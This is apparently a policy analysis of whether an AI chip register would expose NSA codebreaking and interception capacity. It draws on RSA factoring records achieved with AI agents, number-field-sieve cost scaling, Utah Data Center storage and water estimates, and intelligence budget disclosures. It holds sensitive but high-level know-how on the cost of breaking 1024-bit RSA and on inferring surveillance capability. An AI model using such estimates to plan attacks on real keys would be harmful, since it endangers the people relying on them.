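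Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September 2026. He used an old algorithm, the number field sieve, and open-source software that he adapted to GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100, with the help of AI coding agents. A Slovak-language summary of his technical account, by kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, gives the cost of each stage:

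| Stage | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 643 |
| Sieving | 3,813 |
| Linear algebra | 467 |

The total cost would have been about $414,000 at market prices, and the main computation took about two weeks. Lu estimated that his changes made sieving roughly ten times cheaper than with the best previous public method.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude, the company's AI model. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of 1,100 GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it ran on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with fleets of data-center GPUs could now attack 1024-bit keys.

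A rough calculation supports him. The running time of the number field sieve grows approximately as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>)

where *N* is the number to factor. By this formula a 1024-bit key is 30 times harder than RSA-896 and 77 times harder than RSA-260. Scaling up from either record gives an answer of about 1,000 GPU-years, or some $30 million at the prices Lu used. Adrian and colleagues warn that estimates from the formula alone are often wrong by a factor of 10, though these start from records much closer to the target than theirs did.

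By the same formula, a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896, and would take a trillion GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial monitoring site, gives the same ratio. Even a 1,536-bit key, which is an unusual size, would take about 90 million GPU-years.

If the NSA filled its Utah site with H100s, at about 10 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, it could run 52,000 of them. If they performed like the GPUs in these records and the work divided perfectly among them, though the linear algebra can't be divided quite that well, they would break a 1024-bit RSA key in a week and a 2048-bit key in 20 million years. A tenth as many chips would take ten weeks and 200 million years.

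Here a rival can learn something from the number of chips, because each RSA key is a separate factoring job. The count determines how many 1024-bit keys the agency could break in a year, which is about 50 with the full site and five with a tenth of it. A government with thousands of old devices that still used such keys could estimate how many were at risk. The estimate would help it decide which devices to replace first, but it would have to replace them all anyway, because many other GPU owners can attack them too. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and to factor such keys. Keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

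### What the other register entries could give away

The case for secrecy is stronger for how a machine is built, as the stages of the number field sieve show. Sieving splits into many independent searches, so the chips hardly need to communicate, and neither do chips trying keys by brute force. In the linear algebra, however, all the chips work on one problem. Lu's matrix had 656 million rows and 98.4 billion nonzero entries. Recording the position of each entry in four bytes takes nearly 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least five would have to share the matrix and exchange results at every step. For a 1024-bit RSA key, Adrian and colleagues expected about 8.7 billion rows, 13 times as many.

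The NSA's 1995 article on supercomputers ranked large shared memories above raw speed. It suggested that the government might have to intervene to secure a supply of large, fast static memory chips, which manufacturers could make but had little commercial reason to. A foreign service that saw the NSA buying such an unusual component could learn more about the agency's methods than it could from the number of processors.

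For the register in the draft agreement, this means that some entries are much more sensitive than others:

| Article V entry | What a rival could infer about codebreaking |
|---|---|
| Location | Nothing by itself |
| Type of AI chip | Speed and memory; a custom design might point to one kind of attack |
| Quantity | How many jobs of a known kind the site could do in a year |
| Serial numbers | Nothing about methods, though they might help to trace purchases |
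| Interconnects | Whether the site suits one large problem or many separate ones |
| Update every 90 days | A sudden expansion or a change of hardware |

The chip type and the interconnects are the entries most likely to expose a method, especially in combination. Thousands of chips with little memory and slow links would suggest brute force or sieving. But an ordinary AI cluster reveals little, because training a large model also requires plenty of memory and fast links.

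The NSA has used custom machines for decades, from Harvest, a codebreaking computer that IBM built for it in the 1960s (Schneier, 2026, *On the NSA's Supercomputer from the 1960s*), to WindsorGreen, whose design papers later leaked. Someone who knew the layout of a custom chip might be able to work out which calculation it was for. If the draft's unwritten annex counted these machines' chips as AI chips, the agency would have a good argument for withholding the chip type and interconnects. That argument would not apply to commercial GPUs in the same building.

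A sudden expansion in the 90-day updates could also signal a breakthrough. An agency that discovered a cheap way to break 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman would want to buy the hardware at once, and a rival watching the register might notice. The risk is real, but the signal would be ambiguous. Adrian and colleagues knew that two codebreaking budgets had risen sharply, and the heading of at least one named its purpose, but they still could not tell what the money had bought.

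Another argument for secrecy is that it keeps rivals uncertain. A government that does not know what the NSA can break may spend money on stronger encryption, or avoid a fast channel and send a courier. This can also hurt the agency, which cannot intercept messages that nobody transmits. The agency would benefit most if its targets trusted the channels it could read and feared the ones it could not, but vagueness about the size of a data center does not bring that about. Uncertainty also adds little burden when a target is choosing a key length. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key makes brute force 2<sup>128</sup> times harder for a modest increase in computing, so a cautious target can use the longer key.

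### Better methods and stolen keys

Even a complete hardware inventory would leave out improvements in method, some of which were large. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues predicted that a 768-bit discrete logarithm would take 37,000 core-years. Another team computed one in 2016 in about 4,900 core-years because it had better software and a better way of choosing the polynomial. For the 512-bit primes, new software cut the linear algebra from 60,000 core-hours to 9,000 on the same hardware. With Lu's tenfold saving on sieving, an agency could do ten times as much sieving without adding hardware.

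The NSA probably has improvements of its own, but the register has no entry for software. In 1995 the agency estimated that the software it had accumulated for its supercomputers represented close to $3 billion of development effort.

A mathematical advance can matter much more than any of these savings. An attack that uses a newly found flaw may run in hours on a small machine, while the best public method would take millions of years on a large one. Decrypting messages with a stolen key takes almost no computing. The VPN system in the leaked documents drew on a database of keys that the NSA already knew, and the router implants removed the need to intercept the handshake.

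All these errors would lead a rival to underestimate the agency. A rival could use the register to work out the least that an agency can do with published methods, but never to show that an attack was beyond it. A government that relaxed its encryption after seeing a small cluster would be taking a foolish risk. Sensible targets already assume that the NSA can afford any attack with a known price in the millions, so the entry would change little for them.

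### AI systems that find weaknesses

Until recently, mathematical advances in codebreaking came from people. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and neither affected systems in use. Matthew Green, another of the cryptographers behind the Diffie-Hellman study, noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could check it.

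The next findings did concern systems in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies had planned to move to the new standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

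This makes an intelligence agency's AI clusters harder to distinguish from its codebreaking clusters. The NSA could use the same GPUs to run an AI model that looks for a flaw, to carry out the attack, and to translate the messages it decrypts. The agency would struggle to argue that a cluster was only for codebreaking and therefore had nothing to do with AI.

If AI models do cryptographic research, the agency also gains a new argument for secrecy, because its number of AI chips is a rough measure of how much of that research it can do. A rival might reasonably worry more about 50,000 chips than about 5,000. But nobody outside the two companies knows how much computing their discoveries took, and no formula like the one for factoring converts chips into new mathematics. Model quality probably matters as much as the number of chips, and the register would not describe the agency's models.

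The US government has told its rivals much more about broken cryptography than they could learn from a chip count. On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", in the central passage reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials said there was no immediate threat, but that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

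The NSA wrote of a significant threat, while a separate joint statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026), officials and the two companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

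A foreign intelligence service could learn from the NSA's call that somebody had found a real weakness in cryptography that people were using, that the US government knew about it, and that current AI models could find it. Because the recommended remedy was post-quantum standards, the service could also infer that the weakness was probably in the older public-key systems. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, publicly advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A rival could immediately change its own encryption and use its own AI models to look for the flaw.

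Compared with that, an entry for 50,000 GPUs in Utah would be of little use to a foreign codebreaker. It would not point to any cipher, let alone suggest that one had a flaw. The comparison has a limit, because the NSA chose to issue its warning and got better protection for American networks in return. Registering a cluster would not bring that benefit, and an agency may accept one loss for a good reason while refusing another. Still, the NSA knew that foreign governments would read the warning and that some would stop using encryption the NSA might have been able to break.

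Those governments can protect only their future messages this way. In its call, the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Any messages the NSA has recorded from those governments are likewise open to later decryption.

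## What a data center's size reveals about interception

An agency that records encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later needs somewhere to keep them. A rival might therefore try to work out how much an agency intercepts from how much it can store. The NSA asserted something close to this in a letter about the Utah site's water use. The inference takes four steps:

1. The rival converts power or floor area into a number of racks, the cabinets that hold servers and drives. The result depends on how closely the racks stand and how much power each one draws.
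2. It converts racks into storage capacity. For this it must know how many racks hold drives instead of processors, and how much each drive holds.
3. It converts capacity into the volume of data retained. Some of the space may be empty, and some may hold second copies.
4. It converts the volume retained into the volume intercepted, which depends on how much the agency filters out before storing anything, how far it compresses the rest, and how long it keeps it.

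The register in the draft AI agreement would list chips but not drives, so it would provide little more than an address to anyone estimating a site's storage. The government had already published the address, power and floor area of its Utah data center, and several outsiders used them to estimate how much the site could store.

### Estimates of the Utah site's storage

The estimates ran from exabytes to yottabytes. An exabyte is a million terabytes, a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes, and a yottabyte is 1,000 zettabytes.

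The yottabyte figure came from James Bamford, a journalist who has written several books about the NSA. In 2009 he took a Pentagon projection of yottabytes as a clue to how much the Utah site would hold. Schneier's *James Bamford on the NSA* (2009) quoted the passage and called it hyperbole. Bamford's 2012 article in Wired again mentioned Pentagon ambitions to store yottabytes, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *America’s new data centre makes UK surveillance plans seem petty* (2012).

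The projection appears in *Data Analysis Challenges* (2008), a report by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the Defense Department. It concerned data from military sensors, such as those on surveillance drones, and the panel rejected it as "not credible". The chart behind it included unnamed future sensors and stacked the sensors' outputs on a logarithmic scale, which in effect multiplied them instead of adding them. JASON calculated that 1.6 yottabytes would hold a picture of the Earth's whole surface, at one byte per square metre, for every second of a century.

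William Binney, a former NSA technical director turned whistleblower, put the Utah Data Center's capacity at 5 zettabytes in 2013. He told a reporter that this would hold about 100 years of the world's communications and leave room for codebreaking machines. NPR's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013) gave no rack count or drive size to support the figure. In a 2012 legal declaration, Binney had written of "multiples of ten" exabytes, roughly a hundredth as much. Lux Ex Umbra's blog post *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013) suggests that his larger figures referred to future growth.

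Two internet engineers used blueprints that Forbes had obtained to estimate how much data the NSA's Utah data center could store. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, a digital library, assumed 10,000 racks at 10 square feet each, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Blueprints Reveal NSA's Utah Mega Storage Center Is Not Quite So Mega*. He also assumed that each rack held 1.2 petabytes (1,200 terabytes), according to a Slashdot post by cold fjord, *NSA Utah Data Center Blueprints Reveal It Holds Less Than Thought*. Paul Vixie, founder of the Internet Systems Consortium, allowed 13 square feet per rack, with more space between racks, and assumed that each held less data, according to Dice's *Blueprints Show Limits to NSA Mega Datacenter* (2013).

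| Source | Estimate in exabytes | Basis | Multiple of Vixie's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamford, 2009 and 2012 | 1,000,000 or more | Projection for military sensors | 330,000 |
| Binney, 2013 | 5,000 | Not given | 1,700 |
| Kahle, 2013 | 12 | 10,000 racks of 1.2 petabytes | 4 |
| Lux Ex Umbra, 2013 | 7 to 10 | 3,300 to 4,000 racks of up to 2.5 petabytes; 30 megawatts at opening | 2 to 3 |
| Vixie, 2013 | Less than 3 | Wider spacing, less data per rack | 1 |

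The highest and lowest estimates are about five and a half orders of magnitude apart. The published power figure rules out the top two. Kahle estimated that disk storage needed about 4.2 megawatts per exabyte, so 5 zettabytes would have needed 21,000 megawatts, more than 300 times the site's technical load. A yottabyte would have needed more electricity than the world was generating.

The other estimates are within a factor of four of each other, but they agree partly by luck. Kahle assumed about three times as many racks as Lux Ex Umbra did and half as much data in each. The Salt Lake Tribune reported a rough density of 50 petabytes per 1,000 square feet, which gives 5 exabytes if it holds across the whole raised floor.

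The blog Lux Ex Umbra argued that Vixie's figure was too low, because a site that used 30 megawatts to store 3 exabytes would be implausibly inefficient. That objection assumes that nearly all the equipment is for storage, but each of the four halls also holds computing servers, according to the newspaper account quoted in WL Central's *Bluffdale* (2013). If drives used only 40 percent of the power, Vixie's figure would be about right. Using tape, however, could raise the total to 15 or 20 exabytes, according to the blog, because tape takes less floor space and far less power than disks.

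People also drew conclusions about the NSA's intentions from these numbers. Allan Friedman, then at the Brookings Institution, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the site could store far more than the contents of every American's hard drives. That would be true if its capacity were 5 zettabytes, or 16 terabytes for each American. A capacity of 10 exabytes would provide only 32 gigabytes each, less than a tenth of an ordinary laptop drive at the time.

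The NSA's silence about its capacity allowed inflated figures to spread, and a foreign government that believed them had reason to be more careful about what it sent. This may not have helped the agency. DSHR's Blog's *Storing all that stuff* (2013) suggests one possible benefit, arguing that agencies gain from exaggerating their powers because a frightened public censors itself. But that is a motive for keeping the public at home uncertain, and has little to do with protecting a source abroad.

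### From stored data to intercepted data

Suppose that a rival somehow learned the exact capacity and knew that the drives were full. It could then estimate the agency's daily intake with this formula:

volume intercepted per day = (storage × compression ratio) ÷ (share kept × days kept × number of copies)

A site with 10 exabytes of storage and no compression could hold one copy of everything an agency intercepts over three days at an intake of 3,300 petabytes a day, more than the entire internet carried per day in 2013. It could also hold two copies of everything the agency intercepts over five years at an intake of 2.7 petabytes a day. The same storage capacity is therefore consistent with intake rates that differ by a factor of 1,200.

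A data center's total storage could be a misleading guide to how much data an agency intercepts. According to Lux Ex Umbra, the NSA "touches" about 29 petabytes of internet data a day, a figure from one of the agency's own documents, and reportedly deleted most of it after three days. Three days of that traffic would fill less than 1 percent of a 10-exabyte site. A rival who assumed that the site held a year of traffic would have estimated the daily intake almost correctly, but the assumed retention period would have been wrong for most of the data.

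Filtering matters at least as much. Video made up about 85 percent of internet traffic, and an agency doesn't need to store another copy of a film each time someone watches it. Aftergood (2009) noted in *Yottabytes and the Data Analysis Challenge* that physicists and astronomers already filter their data so that they store far less than their instruments produce. An agency can do the same at the point of interception, so that the discarded traffic never reaches a data center.

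According to the Internet Archive, Kahle calculated that a year of American phone calls would take 272 petabytes uncompressed and fit in less than 5,000 square feet. He also calculated that compression could cut the volume to between a quarter and a half of that. Transcripts would take much less space than audio, and metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, takes even less. Thomas Drake, a former senior NSA executive, told The Daily Dot, "I can put the metadata of the world in one room." Records that expose a whole network of people could therefore fit in a small site, and a large site might be full of recordings that nobody will play.

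The size of one building also doesn't show how much storage an agency has in total. emptywheel's *Seeing Through the Blizzard to Utah* lists at least six other NSA sites with sizeable storage, from Maryland to Hawaii. The NSA and the CIA also rely on isolated commercial clouds such as Amazon's, according to Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets*. A complete register would narrow this gap for AI chips, but it would list a cloud company's building without naming the agency that rents it.

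### What a correct total would leave hidden

Even the true volume of intercepted data would not identify the people who sent it. Ten petabytes could be Russian military traffic or Brazilian email. A target that wants to protect itself needs to know whether the agency has its messages, and it cannot learn that from the total.

The total also doesn't show how the agency got the data. Under Section 702, an American surveillance law aimed at foreigners abroad, the NSA takes some communications from the internet's main cables, which it calls upstream collection, and gets others from internet companies. In a 2013 statement quoted in a court declaration by Rumold (2014), Senator Dianne Feinstein said upstream was about 10 percent of the collection under this law. If the proportions were reversed, the storage would look the same, but a foreign government would need different defenses. For example,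 a government that avoided American email providers could still be sending its traffic through a tapped cable.

The equipment that provides access may be small. Mark Klein, a former AT&T employee, revealed that the NSA had installed splitters, which copy everything passing through them, in the company's internet cables. A splitter contains no AI chips and would not appear in the register.

Finally, an encrypted message takes up as much space as a readable one, so an observer cannot tell from the number of drives how much of a stored collection the agency can read. That depends on the agency's codebreaking and its stolen keys.

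### Growth and cable landings

Agencies have a better argument for hiding changes in a data center's size over time. If the retention period and the number of copies stay the same, a rival that watches one site for years can tell from a doubling of storage that the agency is keeping twice as much, without knowing either figure. A sudden jump might reveal a new source. The rival could compare the date of the jump with the opening of a cable or a change in its own networks, then look for where its data is being intercepted.

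The method fails when the agency changes how long it keeps data, as the Utah site may illustrate. The site greatly expanded the NSA's storage, but by Lux Ex Umbra's reasoning its main effect would have been to let the agency keep intercepted data that it had been deleting after three days. A rival that took the new building as evidence of a new source could have searched for a leak that did not exist. Better drives also make a building's size less informative. Drive capacity for a given cost had grown tenfold every 4.2 years, and capacity per watt at a similar rate, so an agency that replaced its drives at that pace would have gained about 15 percent more storage each quarter with no visible change to the building.

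Location can reveal more than size. Undersea cables come ashore at a limited number of places, and copying all their traffic to a distant site is expensive, so an agency has reason to filter the data on computers near a landing point. If a register showed a government cluster in a small coastal town with a cable station and little else, a rival could probably infer which cable was being tapped and stop using it.

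The draft agreement's low threshold makes this risk worse, because even three eight-chip H100 servers in a back room would have to be registered with their location. Some landing points also have commercial data centers, which would make such a room less conspicuous. Elsewhere the agency would have to move the chips inland, use fewer of them, or accept that it might lose the source. This is the most specific of the possible harms to interception, because a single register entry could point to a single access point.

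The location of a remote storage site does not reveal which cables the NSA taps. Harvey Davis, the agency's director for installations and logistics, told NPR that the availability and relatively low cost of electricity had put Utah at the top of its list. He added that analysts can work far from the data, as long as it reaches the network.

### When AI does the reading

For a long time, agencies could collect more than their staff could examine. In 2008 JASON repeated a complaint from military and intelligence circles that "70 % of the data we collect is falling on the floor", and described fully automated analysis as a distant prospect. AI models now do some of the analysis. In September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI would help analysts sift large collections and do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

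This strengthens the agency's case against a register. Processing increasingly determines how much intercepted material anyone or anything examines, and AI chips, unlike drives, are what the register would count. A rough calculation shows how much a rival could learn. A language model performs about two FLOP per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or word fragment, that it reads. For a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters, on an H100 running at half its peak speed:

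990 trillion × 0.5 ÷ (2 × 10 billion) ≈ 25,000 tokens per second

If an email averages 500 tokens, one chip could process about 4.3 million emails a day. Lux Ex Umbra estimates, on generous assumptions, that the world sent about 18 billion emails a day in 2013, excluding spam and duplicates. Processing them all would take about 4,300 chips. A model with 100 million parameters, good enough for crude sorting, would need only 43, while one that used a trillion parameters for every token would need 430,000. A rival who knew the number of chips but not the model could therefore misjudge the volume examined by a factor of 10,000.

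Sixteen H100s, the draft's threshold, could read 68 million emails a day with the 10-billion-parameter model. On the same assumptions, that is all the email about nine million people write in a day. Any cluster in the register would be big enough to read a foreign ministry's email many times over, so a ministry that learned a cluster's exact size would have no reason to change its precautions.

The agency also uses its chips for other work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that NSA officials argued they would find it much harder to detect and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems without Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials were also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing AI models, and the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wants access to all of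 them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for the spy agencies, amid fears that a shortage was holding them back in testing and deploying new models. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy about 290,000 chips, more than five times as many as the Utah site could power. But the money is for several agencies, and for using the models as well as testing them, so the total does not show what the NSA spends on testing or how many chips will examine intercepted messages.

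Staffing also limits how much finished intelligence the NSA can produce. The agency wants AI to enhance its analysts' work, not replace them, Kosiba said in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. He also said a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and make sure the agency is complying with the law, according to ExecutiveGov. If the NSA keeps to that, doubling its chips will not double its finished intelligence unless it also finds more people to do the checking, and the register would not include them.

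## What happened when figures about intelligence computing became public

An agency that objects to declaring its chips is predicting what rivals would do with the numbers. Officials have made similar predictions about other figures that later became public, so their predictions can be compared with what followed. The best-documented cases are the Utah Data Center's water consumption and the annual US intelligence budget total, because in both an official wrote down the expected harm before the release. Details of the NSA's machines have also become public, through an unofficial list from 1994 and a leak of codebreaking designs from a university.

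### The fight over Utah's water records

The Utah Data Center evaporates water to cool its computers. It buys the water from Bluffdale, the small city next to it, and in December 2013 the reporter Nate Carlisle asked the city for the consumption records under Utah's open-records law. His newspaper, The Salt Lake Tribune (2014), reported that Utah is the country's second most arid state and that Bluffdale had given the agency a discount. The NSA paid $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, while other large customers typically paid $3.25, according to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered To Disclose How Much Water It Uses*.

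Bluffdale refused to release the water records, citing the NSA's unwillingness and a state law against disclosing records that would endanger government property or programs. In a letter quoted in Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data*, David Sherman of the NSA wrote that someone who worked out the rate of water use could "ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" of the center, and then deduce how much intelligence the agency was collecting and keeping.

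Carlisle appealed to the State Records Committee, which heard the case in March 2014. Bluffdale's attorney, Vaughn Pickell, spoke on behalf of military lawyers. He explained a step that Sherman had left out, that water use would reveal electricity use, which would in turn reveal computing power. He also said that releasing the records would violate federal law. Carlisle argued that the NSA's wishes were irrelevant because Bluffdale had created and held the records.

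The committee voted 5-0 for release, Fox News reported. Ernest Rowley, who represented local governments on the panel, said the water belonged to the public. Patricia Smith-Mansfield, the governor's designee, did not think the figures would jeopardise the NSA, according to DatacenterDynamics. The Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* shows that Carlisle had asked for daily water usage, the city's water agreements with the NSA and related correspondence. The panel's job was to enforce an open-records law, so its vote is weak evidence about what a foreign analyst could do with the figures.

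Bluffdale then released monthly water totals from January 2012 to February 2014. They ranged from 58,000 gallons in April 2012 to 6.2 million in July 2013, and the city manager said the average was between two and four million gallons a month, according to FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* (2014).

In its peak month, the NSA's Utah center used 200,000 gallons of water a day, far less than planned. The Army Corps of Engineers had predicted 1 million gallons a day, the newspaper's figure was 1.2 million, and KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* gave an upper limit of 1.7 million. Peak use was 17 percent of the newspaper's figure and 12 percent of the upper limit.

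Outsiders disagreed about what these numbers meant. James Bamford told the Associated Press (2014) that the center was probably not fully running, because engineers who had built many data centers would not have misjudged the water so badly. The newspaper's own story, quoted in O'Hara's *Water tips the use of Power in NSA Utah Data Center* (2014), also suggested that the center was operating below its planned capacity. Pete Ashdown, who ran a local internet company, thought the consumption was suspiciously high. His 10,000-square-foot data center had used 115,000 gallons in a month, and he asked why an unfinished building needed millions.

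Mark Monroe, an engineer who designs data centers, gave Data Center Knowledge a more careful reading. He said engineers size a cooling system for the hottest hour of the hottest day with every machine running, so a fully loaded center might average only 20 to 30 percent of the planned figure. He still thought the Utah site was most likely below full capacity, and that it was also saving water by cooling with outside air when the weather allowed.

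If Monroe and Bamford were right, the bills revealed something about the site, but little that was new. Newspapers had reported the electrical failures six months earlier. The highest water reading came in July 2013, before the center's planned opening, so water use was a poor measure of how much computing the center did.

### From gallons to megawatts

Later records allow a fairer test, because by then the center was in operation. Between June 2021 and May 2022 it used more than 128 million gallons, according to Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water*. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. An outsider could therefore estimate the site's average power like this:

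average power ≈ gallons evaporated × 2.55 kilowatt-hours ÷ hours of evaporative cooling

The total on the water bill doesn't show how much of the water evaporated or how many hours a year the center used evaporative cooling. Some of the water drains away instead of evaporating, and an NSA spokesperson said the center had returned about 27 percent of its water to Bluffdale or to the Jordan River. The hours depend on the weather and the equipment. Wes Swenson, chief executive of Novva, a nearby data center company, said outside air cooled his site for about 4,000 hours a year. The table shows what the same 128 million gallons would imply under different assumptions.

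| | Water cooling all year | Outside air for 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All the water evaporates | 37 megawatts | 69 megawatts |
| 27 percent drains away | 27 megawatts | 50 megawatts |

These figures cover the whole building, including fans, lighting and electrical losses, so the computers would use somewhat less. The lowest estimate puts the site at less than half of its published technical load of 65 megawatts, and the highest puts it close to full. Water bills can give a rough idea of how heavily the NSA uses the site, which the defense budget does not. They are a poor way to learn its capacity, which the Pentagon had published four years before Sherman's letter.

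The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the site relies on evaporation. Someone who did not know that, and who compared the NSA's center with others nearby, could go much further wrong. Grist published these figures, which cover October 2024 to September 2025 except where the table notes otherwise:

| Data center | Gallons in a year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, Bluffdale | 126 million | 65 megawatts of technical load |
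| Aligned, West Valley | 80 million | Not given |
| Aligned, West Jordan | 47.4 million | Not given |
| Meta, Eagle Mountain | 35 million (2024) | More than 1 million megawatt-hours a year |
| eBay, South Jordan | 19.5 million | Not given |
| DataBank, Bluffdale | 7.7 million | 2.5 times the NSA's data center space |
| Novva, West Jordan | 3 million | 1.5 million square feet |

Meta's site used about 35 gallons of water per megawatt-hour of electricity. At that ratio, the NSA's water use would imply an average load of more than 400 megawatts, over six times what the building's computers can draw. Novva recirculates its coolant in closed pipes, and Swenson estimates that its campus would have used 250 million gallons a year with evaporative cooling. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on data center energy, raised this objection to Sherman's letter in 2014 and repeated it in June 2026, when he told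 Deseret News (2026) that averages "don't mean anything" because water use depends on each center's design and location.

Changes over time are more revealing. The early average of two to four million gallons a month is 24 to 48 million a year, so consumption had at least doubled by 2022. A rival could reasonably conclude that the NSA had filled much of the building by then. After that the total barely changed, from 128 million gallons to 126 million. The water records don't show whether the site had reached its limit or kept growing while the agency replaced evaporative coolers with dry ones, as the spokesperson said it was doing.

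The NSA's later conduct is hard to reconcile with its warning. In 2022 the spokesperson volunteered the share of water that drains away, which is one of the two things an analyst most needs, to show that the agency was a responsible neighbour. Knowing that share lowers the range in the table from 37–69 megawatts to 27–50. If the agency had still believed Sherman's argument, it would have had good reason to withhold the figure.

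In 2014 the agency had another reason to dislike attention to its water supply. A Utah legislator had introduced a bill to cut it off in protest at surveillance, and a committee approved the bill in March before it died. The threat to the site was real, but it came from Utah politics rather than a foreign intelligence service. Bluffdale's council later removed the state panel from its appeals process, according to the Associated Press' *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*, though Pickell said the change was unrelated to the NSA case.

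### The intelligence budget total

The dispute over the intelligence budget lasted longer, and the official predictions were more detailed. For decades the United States kept even its total spending on intelligence secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, President Clinton authorised publication of the total in April 1996 on the ground that it would do no harm. The figure still did not appear. Steven Aftergood, who worked for the group, requested it from the CIA and then sued.

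In October 1997 the CIA gave way and published the figure, $26.6 billion. CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* said the release did not jeopardise the agencies' missions, but ruled out publishing figures for single agencies or programs. The following March, CIA's *Disclosure of the Aggregate Intelligence Budget for FY98* (1998) announced a second total, $26.7 billion.

Then the disclosures stopped. When Aftergood sued for the 1999 budget request, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the court that the figure was classified Confidential. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (1998), he explained that he had released the second total only because it was less than 0.4 percent higher than the first, a change too small for an adversary to connect with any particular program. By 2003 Aftergood was suing for the 2002 total, which Tenet had classified one level higher,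 as Secret.

Tenet (2003), in *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, gave several reasons under oath:

- Adversaries could match rises and falls in the total to particular intelligence programs.
- An official total would give them a benchmark for testing their guesses about where Congress had hidden intelligence money in the public budget.
- Changes from year to year would show whether Congress thought American intelligence was adequate.
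- Foreign services that no longer had to work out the total could put their analysts onto other American secrets.

The last of these arguments would justify hiding anything a rival wants to know, however trivial, because every answered question saves the rival some work. The second has more force because it describes a definite procedure, in which an analyst adds up the suspicious items in the public budget, compares the sum with the true total, and adjusts the guess.

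Tenet also offered a version of the mosaic argument. In October 2002 he had publicly told Congress that counterterrorism made up nearly 10 percent of the CIA's budget request, and he argued that this made it more important to keep the total intelligence budget secret. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the percentage was a share of the CIA's budget and the total covered every agency. An adversary with both numbers would still have needed the CIA's share of the total to work out its counterterrorism spending.

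Aftergood replied, in a filing hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, that the Department of Energy already published its own intelligence spending every year and described what it was for. Lawsuits to force disclosure of total intelligence spending still failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. In 2004 the CIA was still refusing to release its budgets for 1947 to 1970 because it said they would reveal intelligence methods. Government Executive's *CIA refuses to release historical budget data* (2004) reported that the agency could not reconstruct its own total for 1965.

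Congress ended the argument in 2007 by requiring the director of national intelligence to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the budget's two parts, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended. Since February 2011 the government has also had to publish the budget request, the kind of figure Tenet withheld in 1998. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives both parts from 2007 onwards. Together they grew from $63.5 billion in 2007 to $101.1 billion in 2025.

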